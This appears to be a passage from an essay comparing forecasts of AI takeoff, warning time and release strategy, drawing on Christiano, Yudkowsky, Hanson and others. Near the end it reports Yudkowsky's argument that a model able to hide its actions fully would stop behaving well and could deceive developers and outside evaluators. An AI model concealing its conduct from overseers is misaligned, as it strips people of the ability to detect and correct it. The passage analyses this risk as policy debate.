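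Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes three beliefs: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. The launch cases are evidence mainly about the third, because they concern how people respond to a technology rather than how it improves. Someone could accept what the cases suggest about slow economic effects and still expect superintelligence next year.

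### Warning time and preparation

In 2018, Christiano thought governments could count on seeing weaker AI systems transform industries before AI became dangerous, and that they would have time to experiment with safety measures during that period. His advice in 2026 was based on having much less time. He wants developers to share evidence about risks with outsiders, slow down where necessary, and pause improvements to algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

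If Yudkowsky is right, economic growth would accelerate too late to serve as a warning. He also doubts that a clear warning would be enough. During the Covid pandemic, he notes, governments kept their usual approval procedures and did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. Preparation would therefore have to start before the public is alarmed.

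Hanson has argued for waiting to work on the problem, because people will later understand it better and have more resources to deal with it. He says it would have been absurd to ask people in the year 1000 to start a field of research on nuclear war. He makes an exception for extremely lumpy progress. If human-level AI were two centuries away on average but could arrive at any moment, there would be a one-in-200 chance of it arriving each year. He concedes that this might be enough to justify working on the problem now.

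Hanson's rule is to build up a field just before it is needed. By that rule, it is time to prepare, since even Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's two guests, sees a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years. But there is still a risk, which also worries Hanson, that the public will learn to ignore experts if they sound the alarm too often before anything happens.

Aschenbrenner's argument implies that small economic effects from AI so far don't rule out a sudden large one. Revenue and productivity statistics reflect systems that companies have already integrated, which may be two or three generations old. Better indicators would be how long a typical company takes to integrate a new model and whether that time is falling. If it dropped from two years to two months across several industries, a large economic jump could follow even without a better model.

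Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough time to adapt rules one sector at a time. They recommend making institutions more resilient to failures and attacks rather than restricting who may build powerful AI. This is sensible on the other views too, since stronger computer security and faster public-health responses would be useful whether AI's effects came gradually or suddenly. The disagreement is over whether resilience is enough, since it would help a hospital survive a cyberattack but probably wouldn't help anyone regain control of a superintelligence.

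### Releasing models in small steps

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases each model soon after building it instead of saving several years of progress for one launch. Users and regulators encounter a slightly better system each time and can learn from its failures while they are still minor. At the pace METR most recently measured, a company that releases a model every month would increase the length of tasks its AI can complete by about 21 percent per release, far less than if it waited nine months. Frequent releases also prevent a backlog of unused capability.

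Small steps in capability can have large effects, as ChatGPT showed. A popular release can also speed up the AI race, even if it was meant to make the race safer. Much of the boom in AI spending since 2023 was a response to the demand ChatGPT revealed. If releasing models earlier makes superintelligence arrive sooner, people may have less time to prepare, even if they see more intermediate models.

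Yudkowsky objects that operators may learn the wrong lesson from weaker systems. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it otherwise, but an AI that could hide everything would not have that reason. The operators would have seen successive models behave better and better, and the trend would break when their experience mattered most.

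Public releases also don't show what is happening inside a company that uses its strongest models for its own research. Holding those models back has its own risk. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a very powerful system would leak or be stolen while its developer delayed release for safety reasons.

A developer could instead show each new internal model to outside evaluators at regular intervals. Governments would learn what the models could do without competitors or criminals getting access to them. The Wrights could similarly have ended much of the disbelief in France in 1905 by flying in front of a few trusted witnesses rather than the public. Outside evaluation would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a model that could deceive its developers could probably deceive the evaluators too.
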